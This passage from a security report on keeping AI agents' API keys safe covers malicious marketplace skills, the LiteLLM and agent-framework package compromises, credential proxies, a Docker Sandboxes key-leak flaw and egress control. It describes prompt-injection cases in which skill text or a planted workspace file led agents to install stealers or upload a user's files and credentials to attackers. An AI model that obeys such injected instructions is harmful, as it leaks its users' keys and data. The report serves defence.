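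OpenClaw directs users who need stronger storage to an external vault, such as 1Password or HashiCorp Vault. Using a vault removes the permanent copy of a key from OpenClaw's database and lets the owner change the key in one place. The gateway still receives the key and holds it in memory. If the gateway signs in to the vault with a credential stored on the same computer, a hostile command may be able to use that credential too.

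Moving keys to someone else's server gives attackers another target. In October 2026, the developer slabb reported in *OpenCode lost the keys that lived in its cloud* that a breach of OpenCode's online console had exposed 1.4% of users' stored API keys, and that some owners had received five-figure bills. People who used only the command-line program, which kept their keys on their own computers, were unaffected.

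## Extensions and packages that run with the agent's permissions

Users extend an agent with skills, tool servers and libraries, and their code usually runs with the agent's permissions. An attacker who gets a malicious extension installed can steal the agent's keys without finding a flaw in the framework.

### When an extension's code runs

| What the user adds | When the author's code runs | What it can read by then |
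|---|---|---|
| Skill | When the agent follows the skill's instructions and starts a script | Anything the agent's own commands can read |
| Tool server | When the framework starts the server, often before the user asks for anything | The server's own keys, inherited environment variables and the user's files |
| Library with a setup script | During installation | The environment and files of the person installing it |
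| Library with code that runs on import | When a program loads the library | The program's environment variables and memory |
| Library with a start-up file | Every time Python starts | The environment and files of whoever started Python |

A skill can influence the agent before any of its scripts run. According to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the agent reads each skill's name and description when a session starts, and loads the full instructions when a request matches the description. Once the instructions are in the model's context, the agent may carry them out with its ordinary tools. A tool server also supplies descriptions that the model reads, so it can influence the agent through text as well as run its own code.

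A library runs as part of the program that loads it. In May 2026, attackers added code to version 2.4.6 of mistralai, a Python package for using Mistral's models. The code ran on import and downloaded a program that stole credentials, according to *mistralai PyPI 2.4.6 Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026). Each time Python starts, it also checks its package folder for files ending in .pth and runs certain lines in them, so a library that includes such a file can run code even if no program imports it.

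### The malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Koi Security began auditing it in late January 2026 and on 1 February disclosed a campaign it called ClawHavoc. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills Koi examined were malicious. Of these, 335 used a fake prerequisite to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs.

In a typical case, the skill's instructions listed a supposed helper program called openclaw-agent as a prerequisite. They directed Windows users to a password-protected download and Mac users to a web page with a script to paste into the terminal. This could trick the user, or an agent that treated the prerequisite as an ordinary setup step.

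The stolen data included model API keys, SSH keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers gave their skills names like those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. To publish a skill, they needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old.

Koi later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew. By 5 February another security group, Antiy CERT, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed only 76 by hand, but its researchers did not have time to review every skill their scanner had flagged.

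Many of these skills were copies. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing platforms, and 81% came from two accounts. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from this collection, leaving 193 skills, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. The larger counts therefore show how many malicious skills attackers uploaded to the marketplace, not how many different attacks they devised.

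Chang, Narajala and Habler at Cisco ran the company's own scanner on one third-party skill, "What Would Elon Do?". AllMind's summary of the test, *Personal AI Agents like Moltbot Are a Security Nightmare*, reports nine findings, two of them critical. The skill silently sent data to an outside server and contained a prompt injection.

### Why written instructions escape code scanners

A code scanner looks for patterns common in dangerous programs, such as a command that downloads a file and immediately runs it. An instruction to visit a page and follow the steps there contains no such command. The harmful code is on another website, so the attacker can also replace it after the scan without changing the published skill.

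Yang and colleagues tested scanners on skills that express their attacks mostly in ordinary language. Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills when it used only fixed rules, and 96.8% when a language model also read them. Adding a language model raised the detection rate of NVIDIA's SkillSpector from 11.8% to 64.5%.

One of the scanners, skill-vetter, uses a language model to check skills. In 92 cases, it detected malicious instructions but let the skill through because the skill's files contained no code that carried them out. In other cases, the text was too long for the scanner to pass to the model.

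Legitimate skills also have users install helper programs, and they send keys to online services. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its API key to the company that issued it, which is how signing in normally works. A scanner has to compare a skill's purpose, instructions and code to judge whether the skill is malicious. Attackers can make this harder by splitting an attack between the instructions and a script. The instructions have the agent prepare a file that looks harmless until the script uses it.

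### How well ClawHub's vetting works

In February 2026 OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about seventy antivirus engines, would scan every skill published on ClawHub. OpenClaw also sends VirusTotal the complete skill for an AI analysis (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). The maintainers warned that the scanning was "not a silver bullet", according to TechInformed. They later added ClawScan, which uses a language model to give a verdict based on the scanners' results and information about the publisher. In June they announced a partnership with NVIDIA.

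*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but all three agreed on only 468. Some disagreement is expected, because VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware in files, while SkillSpector looks for excessive permissions and misleading instructions. ClawScan rated 206 skills malicious, including 50 that no scanner had flagged. These verdicts were automated, so the study doesn't show how often the scanners are right.

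Yang and colleagues measured the scanners' accuracy on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. For scanners that use a language model, the ranges below cover the three models the researchers tried.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 68.7% to 94.2% | 7.0% to 22.2% |
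| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 79.8% to 87.5% | 7.3% to 13.6% |
| skill-vetter, which ClawHub does not use | 92.4% to 94.6% | 6.3% to 30.8% |

The test did not include VirusTotal or ClawScan's combined verdict, so ClawHub as a whole may catch more than any one of its scanners. Most of the malicious skills in the test were synthetic, and the scanners tended to do worse on real ones. Their verdicts were also sometimes unstable. AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of one set of real skills across three identical runs.

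Even a fairly accurate scanner can give mostly false warnings when malicious skills are rare. Let b be the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of those that the scanner catches, and f the share of harmless skills that it flags. The share of warnings that are correct is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

With its best model, skill-vetter flagged 93% of malicious skills and 6.3% of harmless ones. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, as ClawScan estimates, only about 4% of skill-vetter's warnings would be correct. If 12% are malicious, as Koi found in early February, about two thirds would be correct. Users therefore have more reason to ignore the remaining warnings as a marketplace removes malicious skills. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues looked up.

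Some malicious skills still got through. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that remained available on ClawHub between February and May 2026. One was a trading assistant with the same kind of fake prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills, and ClawHub's automated audit had passed it. Another hid its malicious text in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, more than many scanners will process. JFrog had publicly reported that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

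Two of the five skills contained no conventional malware. One directed financial advice through links that paid its author a commission. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the author's wallet so that the author could profit from the launch of a new token. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a wider search that found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub and two other marketplaces that scan submissions. SkillsMP, the marketplace in the credential leakage study, has no scanner.

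### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. An installation often holds a key for each provider. Many agent frameworks depend on it, so people may have installed it without choosing to.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages. LiteLLM's founders explain how the attackers probably obtained publishing rights in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026):

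1. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy, an open-source security scanner, to check the project for vulnerabilities. It did not specify a fixed version of Trivy.
2. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system ran the malicious version.
3. All steps of the build shared one environment. The scanner could therefore read the long-lived PyPI credential, which only the publishing step needed.
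4. The attackers used the stolen credential to upload their own versions directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's public source code.

The malicious code in 1.82.7 was in the gateway component. Version 1.82.8 also had a file that ran whenever Python started. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

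A mistake in the attackers' start-up file exposed the theft. The file launched copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, a company that had installed the package. Integrity360 reports that the discovery came at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that someone then closed the public discussion on GitHub and that hundreds of bots filled it with spam. Proulx (2026) found that the attackers had closed the discussion through a compromised GitHub account.

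LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported them. PyPI's number is more reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine. The malicious versions received more than 119,000 downloads in that period, although one automated system can account for many downloads.

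LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or run either version to replace every credential on the affected system, including API keys, cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys and Kubernetes tokens. The company replaced its own publishing credentials and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate.

### The agent-framework poisoning

On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's library for building agents, to PyPI. The package had about 41,000 downloads a week at the time. Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026). Both were gone by about 21:30, so the first was available for roughly 55 minutes.

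Both versions used a start-up file, as the second LiteLLM release had. The attackers avoided the mistake that exposed the LiteLLM theft by making their program set a marker that stopped it from running again in the processes it started. They also gave the program names that made it look like ordinary diagnostic software.

The program looked for environment variables with names containing words such as TOKEN, KEY or OPENAI. On Linux it also searched the environment variables of other running programs. It copied Azure sign-in files, Git passwords and .env files. It also requested new tokens from Azure and Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for building and releasing software. Version 1.26.2 requested them from GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build service, as well. If an organisation's Azure account accepted tokens from a GitHub build, the attackers could exchange the build's token for access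 to Azure without stealing a stored key.

On the example laptop, the program would have taken both keys stored in environment variables, and the cloud key if it was in one of the files the program searched.

As of 22 November, Microsoft had not explained how the attackers got publishing rights, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). Read notes that version 1.26.1 had no matching release in Microsoft's GitHub repository and lacked the source package that normally accompanies a release. This suggests that the attackers uploaded it directly to PyPI, as happened with LiteLLM. In May, attackers had used a stolen token to publish a malicious version of another Microsoft package, durabletask, but Read found no link between the two incidents.

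It is also unclear who noticed the malicious versions first. Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) and Read's analysis both appeared within two hours of the versions' removal.

The attackers limited how much they could collect by sending the data to a free web-testing service that accepts at most 100 requests per address. Read confirmed that the service captured no more than 50. Each request could hold many working credentials, so anyone who ran either version still had to replace the cloud, build-system and package-registry credentials on that machine. They also had to go back to 1.26.0, the last safe version.

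### Why sandboxing the model's code does not help

A sandbox around model-written code protects the framework from that code. LiteLLM and agent-framework are part of the framework, so their code runs outside the sandbox, where the keys are. A start-up file runs before the framework sends its first prompt to the model, so command filters and approval prompts have nothing to check.

If the whole framework ran in a container, the model keys would still be inside it. Limiting network destinations might have blocked both uploads, because neither program sent its data to an address that the real library used.

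### Pinned versions and hashes

Pinning means telling the installer to use one exact version of a package. Users who had pinned LiteLLM to 1.82.6 did not receive the malicious versions. The official Docker image was safe for the same reason.

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no pinned version and fetched the newest one. It based this on the 119,000 downloads, which came to about 780 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700.

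A lock file pins every package a project needs, including those that other packages require. It should also record each file's hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents. The installer recalculates the hash and rejects the file if it differs from the recorded one, so an attacker can't replace an approved version with an altered one.

A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that hashes would not have caught the LiteLLM attack, because the malicious version was a valid PyPI upload with a valid hash. A developer who updated the lock file during those two and a half hours would have pinned the malicious version. Pinning a skill protects even less if its instructions send the agent to a web page that the author can change.

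### A waiting period before updates

A developer can set the installer to ignore any release less than, for example, three days old. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both incidents, because PyPI removed the packages within hours.

A waiting period works only if someone finds the malicious code before the period ends. FutureSearch found the malicious code in LiteLLM because it had installed the new version immediately. If everyone waited, PyPI would depend more on researchers who scan new releases without using them. Three days would also have been too short for the padded ClawHub skill, which stayed available for at least two months.

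The waiting period also delays security fixes. Attackers reached Sysdig's Langflow decoys about 20 hours after the advisory appeared, so a three-day wait would have left a server exposed. PyPI recommends combining the waiting period with a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities and lets urgent fixes through. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used update tools, exempt security updates by default.

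### Publishing without long-lived tokens

With PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a project stores no permanent publishing token. Before publishing, its build service proves to PyPI which project it is working for and receives a short-lived token. LiteLLM adopted this after the attack and began separating its security scans from its publishing step. A compromised scanner would then have no PyPI credential to steal.

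This would also have helped pantheon-agents, another agent package. According to Averlon's *GHSA-93qj-5q5v-3c2h*, attackers used a stolen long-lived token to publish two malicious versions of it in June 2026. The project would also need to delete its old tokens, because an attacker could still use them.

Short-lived tokens don't protect a project if the attacker controls the publishing step, because malicious code there can request a token just as the real code does. Version 1.26.2 of agent-framework got Azure tokens from GitHub builds this way. PyPI therefore recommends that a person approve each release before the build service can publish it.

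Trusted Publishers can also attach a signed record of how a release was built. An installer that required this record could reject direct uploads like the LiteLLM ones, but most users would have to rely on someone else to check the record. ClawHub had proposed signing skills but not yet done so when Koc and colleagues described its vetting.

### Separate permissions for each extension

Pinning versions, waiting before installing new releases and safer publishing all reduce the chance of installing a malicious extension. Giving each extension its own permissions limits what a malicious one can take once it is installed. A weather skill, for example, needs to contact one weather service but doesn't need a GitHub token.

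Tool servers are the easiest to isolate because each is already a separate program. The framework can start each server in its own sandbox, with access to only the keys and network destinations it needs. Libraries are harder to isolate because they share memory with the program that loads them. A developer would have to move the library into another process, which takes work and can slow the program down. Even in a separate process, LiteLLM's gateway would need the providers' keys to work.

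A framework can confine a skill's scripts the same way it can confine a tool server. The skill's instructions are harder to confine because they enter the same context as the user's request, and the model may act on them with any tool it has. The framework would need to restrict the agent's tools for as long as the instructions remain in context. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw lacks the internal separation to do this.

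Many skills already list the tools they expect to use, but the list restricts them only if the framework enforces it. Even then, users would have to judge whether each request is reasonable. Someone who installed the cryptocurrency skill might well have given it access to a wallet, since its stated purpose was to pool money. A spending limit would have capped the loss even if the user didn't recognise the scheme.

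## Keeping keys out of the agent's reach

Spending limits and narrow permissions reduce the harm that code can do with a key. The owner can also keep the key away from the code by using a credential proxy, a service outside the sandbox that adds the key to the agent's requests to online services.

### How a credential proxy works

Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents inside small virtual machines, has a credential proxy on the host computer. Suppose the programmer with the four secrets runs the agent there and asks it to read the GitHub issue. Going by Docker's *Manage credentials*, the request would travel as follows:

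1. The programmer stores the GitHub token on the host, where Docker normally keeps it in the operating system's keychain.
2. Inside the sandbox, the agent finds a placeholder instead of the token. The placeholder is a piece of text that no online service accepts as a key.
3. The agent runs a command that sends a request to GitHub, with the placeholder in the header that normally identifies the sender.
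4. The proxy intercepts the request on the host and checks whether its destination should receive the GitHub token.
5. If so, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
6. GitHub replies, and the proxy passes the reply back to the command.

A command normally encrypts its request so that only GitHub can read it, which would keep the proxy from finding the placeholder in step 4. The command therefore has to accept a certificate from the proxy, which decrypts the request, inserts the token and opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub. Some programs accept only the real server's certificate and won't work this way. OpenClaw, which has a similar proxy, lets users exempt the servers those programs contact, but it can't insert keys into exempted traffic.

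A proxy also lets a framework that runs entirely inside a container or virtual machine call the model with a placeholder key, so the real API key can stay outside.

### Copying a key and misusing it

If the sandbox receives placeholders instead of keys, code running there can't print, save or upload the keys. A carelessly written skill that prints a credential into the model's context, or a malicious library that searches the environment variables, would expose only placeholders. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit had found keys in shell startup files, .env files and configuration files that any account could read. The engineers moved the keys into a proxy beside each agent's container.

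Hostile code can still use the service through the proxy, which adds the token to any request to an approved destination. On the example laptop, an injected command could push malicious code to the programmer's repositories or run up a bill with the model provider. But it would have to do so through the sandbox, and it would lose access when the programmer shut the sandbox down, whereas a copied key would keep working until the programmer revoked it.

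Operators can limit misuse at the proxy, since every request passes through it. The healthcare proxy restricts the number, size and destination of requests. OpenClaw's proxy gives each command its own access, which ends when the command exits, times out or is cancelled by the user. That proxy can't take back data it has already sent.

Some settings put the real credential back in the sandbox. Docker lets a kit, a packaged agent configuration, turn off the placeholder for some sign-ins. Signing in from inside a sandbox that runs a third-party agent can also store the real token there. Keys on the host are also at risk if code in the sandbox can reach outside it. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS Host Files* (2026) reports two flaws that could expose host files or local communication channels outside the workspace. Docker fixed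 both in version 0.42.0.

OpenClaw's proxy is off by default, and its placeholders are available to commands that run on the host but not to commands in OpenClaw's own sandbox. A user therefore has to choose between the proxy, which a hostile command can bypass by reading OpenClaw's unencrypted key database, and the sandbox, where the stored keys aren't available. The proxy still helps prevent accidental leaks, such as a skill printing its environment.

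### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A Docker kit lists the services its agent needs and the domains that should receive each key. Developers can load kits from a registry, a Git repository or a local folder. Version 0.43.0 of Docker Sandboxes, released on 15 September 2026, added an approval step for third-party kits. When a developer approved a kit's request for a key, Docker saved a "binding" that recorded the approved service and domains.

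Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that Docker never read those domains back. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026), the proxy checked only that a binding existed for the service. It took the destination from the kit's latest version and sent the real key there. An attack would take four steps:

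1. The attacker publishes a working kit that asks for the developer's Anthropic key and names Anthropic's own server as the only destination.
2. The developer approves the request.
3. The attacker publishes an update in which one changed line names the attacker's server instead.
4. The developer launches the updated kit. Docker finds the old binding and shows no new prompt, and the proxy sends the real key to the attacker.

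According to Docker's documentation, the program asks again when a kit requests domains outside the existing binding, but it did not do so in Kennedy's test. Kennedy approved a kit for Anthropic's server, then replaced it with a version that named a test server on the same machine. The proxy delivered a dummy key to that server in readable form. The approval remained in effect even after the sandbox in which Kennedy had given it was deleted.

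The sandbox's list of allowed network destinations would not have stopped the theft, because a new version of a kit could add its own server to the list without a prompt. But a kit still could not impersonate one of Docker's built-in agents, and the approval prompt still declined by default.

Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw, but one could have gone unnoticed. Docker's log listed the connection as allowed and did not show that the proxy had inserted a key, so a developer who checked the log after a theft would have found an ordinary entry.

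The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected every version from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. Kennedy tested only the Anthropic integration, but IT之家's *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026) lists 13 built-in services that shared the faulty code, including OpenAI, GitHub, Google and Mistral. Docker makes stored keys available to every sandbox on the machine unless the developer limits them to one, so the stolen key would usually have been the one they all used.

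Version 0.55.0 sends a key only to the destinations listed in its binding and treats a binding that lists none as missing. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to review their earlier approvals and replace their keys if they see suspicious activity. Because the log did not show the most important sign of such activity, anyone who ran an updated third-party kit during those eleven weeks has good reason to replace the keys even without seeing any. Docker's documentation describes an older kit format that needs no binding. The new check would have no approved list for those kits, unless Docker also changed how it handles them.

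The severity scores range from 5.6 to 8.2, partly because they come from two versions of CVSS. Kennedy first gave the flaw 9.3 under version 3.1, then lowered this to 8.2 because the attack begins with a file the developer fetches, not a connection to the developer's machine. Under version 4.0, Kennedy's score is 6.9 and Docker's is 5.6. Version 4.0 rates harm to the faulty program separately from harm to other systems. Docker's rating, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces, includes no harm to other systems, although an attacker would steal an Anthropic key to use an account on Anthropic's servers. A developer can better judge the possible damage from the key's permissions, which neither Kennedy's nor Docker's scores include.

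The general rule for a credential proxy is that the decision to release a key must use the destination the user approved. If A(k) is the set of destinations the user approved for key k, then for every destination d,

release(k, d) ⇒ d ∈ A(k).

Docker correctly recorded which hosts could receive each key, but it checked the request's destination against a list in the kit, which the attacker could change. OpenClaw avoids this by having the user attach exact host names to each key and giving every command a fixed copy of that list at launch. The proxy checks the copy before it decrypts the key, and it never releases a key that has no approved host.

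### Short-lived and narrow tokens

When code has to hold a real token, the token's owner can limit how long it works and what it permits (its scope). Suppose the programmer's GitHub token lasts 90 days and can change every repository the programmer owns. To read one issue, the agent could instead use a token that expires after 15 minutes and can only read issues in one repository.

| What a hostile command copies | What the thief can do | For how long |
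|---|---|---|
| Token with write access to all repositories | Change any of the programmer's code | Up to 90 days |
| Token with the same access but a shorter life | Change any of the programmer's code | Up to 15 minutes |
| Token that reads issues in one public repository | Read issues that are already public | Up to 15 minutes |
| Placeholder for a credential proxy | Nothing from outside the sandbox | No time at all |

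The fraction overstates the protection against a fast attack. On one of VulnCheck's decoy servers, the attacker's program needed about 20 seconds to find the credentials and send them out, and a script could use a stolen token just as quickly. Fifteen minutes is long enough to add malicious code to many repositories. A short lifetime helps more with forgotten copies, because a token in an old log or transcript has usually expired by the time someone finds it.

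The fraction also holds only if the compromised agent can't request another token, which limits the attacker to the lifetime of the stolen one. If the agent can renew its token, the attacker has access for as long as they control the agent, plus up to one token lifetime, because the last token may be brand new when they lose control. With 15-minute tokens, an attacker who controls the agent for two days would have access for up to two days and 15 minutes. A stolen 90-day key would still be worse, because it could keep working for months after the programmer had cleaned the machine.

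Something outside the sandbox should therefore request the tokens and decide when to stop requesting them. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for that session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's credentials. Docker can also fetch a key from a password manager when the proxy needs it. The proxy keeps it for 55 minutes by default, but the key stays valid for as long as its issuer allows.

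Limiting a token's permissions is harder to get right, because someone has to predict what an attacker could do with the permissions that remain. In the first design of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long tasks, the model's code ran in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker who stole those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. The company considered narrower tokens but decided that they relied too much on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with them, which would become less safe as the models improved. Instead, it moved the tokens to where code in the sandbox couldn't access them.

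OpenAI accepts one readable key in the environment where an agent's code runs. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, that key can only connect an environment to the service, and the application's main key stays outside. This seems a reasonable compromise for a key with a single function. A GitHub token that must be able to change code is more dangerous, even if it covers only one repository.

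### Approved websites as a way out

Egress control limits which network destinations the code may contact. Operators usually list the allowed domains and block everything else. This protects any real key that has ended up inside the sandbox, as well as data that a credential proxy doesn't cover, such as the programmer's source code. In Anthropic's phishing test, Claude sent an employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. A list without that address would have blocked the upload.

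A list of allowed domains does not control what code does at those domains. Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's report on Claude Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage. The network check allowed the upload because the domain was approved, and the files went to the attacker's account.

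The supplied key was enough for the attacker to receive the files, so they didn't need to steal one. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session's own token. It now advises engineers to treat allowing a domain as permission to use every function on it.

The same applies to GitHub on the example laptop. Even if a credential proxy guards the programmer's token, hostile code could use the attacker's own token to publish the project folder there. A proxy that accepts only the programmer's credentials and only the operations needed for the task would be a better limit, but someone has to write and maintain a rule for each service. OpenAI's *Shell* more simply recommends allowing only trusted domains that attackers can't use to receive data, but this rules out many of the sites a coding agent needs.

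An approved site can also send the key back. Some testing services repeat the headers of every request in their replies. If a user approves such a service for a real key, the proxy inserts the key into the request and the reply brings it into the sandbox, unless the proxy also filters replies. OpenClaw lists this among the limits of its proxy.

The operator also has to apply the list to every kind of traffic. Before a program contacts a website, it asks a domain name server for the site's numerical address, and it can hide data in the name it looks up. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes how Docker Sandboxes checked web requests against its list but forwarded these lookups unchecked, so code in the sandbox could send data to an attacker's name server. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions from 0.13.0 as affected and 0.33.0 as the fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes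 a related flaw in which Docker blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, when it created a sandbox's network but did not restore the block after its background service restarted.

Something outside the code's control also has to enforce the list. OpenClaw can restrict where ordinary traffic goes, but it does so by setting environment variables that point programs to its proxy. A hostile program can ignore the variables and connect directly. It would still have only the proxy's placeholders, but it could send out anything else it had read. Docker's proxy is outside the virtual machine, so the code can't ignore it.

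### Blocking the metadata service

If the programmer moves the agent from the laptop to a rented cloud server, the sandbox must also block the server's metadata service, which cloud providers usually run at the address 169.254.169.254. Programs on the server can get temporary keys to the cloud account from this service. It requires no password because its designers assumed that any program able to reach it is entitled to the server's permissions.

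Even if the programmer has removed every key from the sandbox's files and environment, hostile code could still get a new one with a web request to the metadata service. This is ambient authority over the network. A credential proxy doesn't help if the code can contact the metadata service directly. Short-lived keys don't help either, since the code can request another whenever one expires. The AgentCore attack also obtained keys this way where a customer had given the sandbox a role. AWS offers a stricter version of the service that requires two requests instead of one. This stops many attacks in which an outsider can only choose a web address for a server to fetch, but code running in the sandbox can make both requests.

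Operators can block the cloud metadata service's address with a network rule and give the server's own account as few permissions as possible, in case the rule fails. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, an open-source system for running sandboxes on a group of servers, includes a policy that rejects any sandbox that shares its host's network, partly to keep sandboxes away from the metadata service. Another design, *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, blocks the metadata service and internal addresses but allows access to the public internet so that the code can download packages. That protects the cloud account, but hostile code could still upload the project's files.

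A later network change can undo the block on the metadata service. Koyeb's *Escaping GKE gVisor sandboxing using metadata* describes an older fault in Google's sandboxed containers, which normally couldn't reach that service. The protection failed after an engineer added a separate network policy. Operators should therefore test from inside the sandbox whether the service is reachable after every network change.

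### Current designs and how well they work

By late 2026 the large AI companies all offered a way to keep keys out of the sandbox, but their network defaults differed.

| Product | How the key stays outside | Network access by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | A proxy fetches the key from a vault when the agent calls a tool | Unrestricted |
| OpenAI's hosted shell | A separate process replaces a placeholder for approved domains | None |
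| Gemini API managed agents | A proxy replaces a dummy token | Unrestricted |
| OpenClaw's proxy | The gateway replaces a placeholder for approved hosts, if the user turns this on | Unrestricted |

Schmid (2026) explains in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* that the Gemini design uses a dummy token because GitHub's command-line program won't start without a token. The agent gives the program the dummy token, and the proxy replaces it with the real one in outgoing requests. Schmid notes in *Gemini Managed Agents* that network access is unrestricted unless the developer adds an allowlist. In Google's version for businesses, however, developers have to declare an allowlist before an agent can use the internet, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*.

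LangChain and Deno also insert keys from outside their sandboxes, and Deno ties each key to named hosts. Anthropic's Managed Agents handle Git differently from the method in the table. The service uses the repository's token to copy the code during setup, then connects the token to Git for later commands. Anthropic reports that the agent never handles the token but doesn't explain in its article where Git keeps it.

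Pluto Security tested Managed Agents from outside. It found that keys in the vault did not enter the sandbox and that the network controls worked once enabled. It said switching to limited networking was the most important change a customer could make to the security settings.

The most detailed test of a key vault is in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, in which researchers at Corvic tested their own product. Code in the sandbox made a successful request to GitHub without holding a key. The researchers then looked for the key in the code's environment variables, in common credential files and in the headers the code had prepared. They also sent requests to unrelated sites and to three services that repeat what they receive. They found no key, and two cloud metadata addresses did not respond. All 16 checks gave the results the researchers had defined in advance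 as passing.

One request in the test also failed, without exposing anything, because the vault sent the provider's key in a header when the provider expected it in the web address.

The vault's maker ran sixteen checks, which are useful evidence that the vault works as designed, but no attacker was trying to defeat it. The checks did not cover redirects or a hostile approved site, for example. The researchers also estimated the remaining risks by judgment, on a scale up to 25. With the vault, their score for theft by sending a key to the wrong site fell from 20 to 4, but their score for a key with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

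Searching a sandbox for keys can also miss the most serious fault in a proxy. Some months before Docker introduced the vulnerability CVE-2026-136998, DZone published a developer's seven probes of Docker Sandboxes, which found no API key in the agent's environment. The same search would have found no key in the vulnerable versions either, because the proxy sent it to the attacker from the host. To find the fault, a tester would have had to approve a kit, change its destination and watch where the key went, as Kennedy did.

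No published experiment appears to have measured how much credential proxies, short-lived tokens or egress control reduce key theft from deployed agents. The Corvic researchers had not yet run a standard prompt-injection benchmark against their vault, and they call this the most valuable next step. The benchmark would need to count misuse as well as copied keys, because otherwise an attack that deleted a repository through the proxy would count as a success for the proxy.

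## How faults are found, patched and cleaned up after

Peyton Kennedy found the fault in Docker Sandboxes by testing one feature by hand. In June 2026 OpenClaw's repository contained 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files, too many to check by hand. Large projects therefore also use static analysis, in which a scanner searches source code for likely faults without running it.

### Scanner rules for agent frameworks

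Scanners with general-purpose rules miss most of the faults in OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues measured this using 446 of the 602 advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. These were the ones for which they could recover the faulty code in a form their scanners could read.

They decided what to look for by applying STRIDE to OpenClaw's three main trust boundaries. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They left out repudiation, which concerns audit logs, and most denial of service, which appears only while a program is running. They split tampering in two, because one part of OpenClaw puts text into prompts and another turns the model's replies into actions, which gave them five categories.

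| Category | Question the code should settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Can this text safely go among trusted instructions? | A project folder's name that OpenClaw inserted into the standing instructions |
| Tool and skill execution | Can this value safely go to a command or loader? | An argument that the shell expands into a file name |
| Permission and isolation | Does this action stay inside its folder or sandbox? | The Claw Chain flaw that returned files from outside the sandbox |
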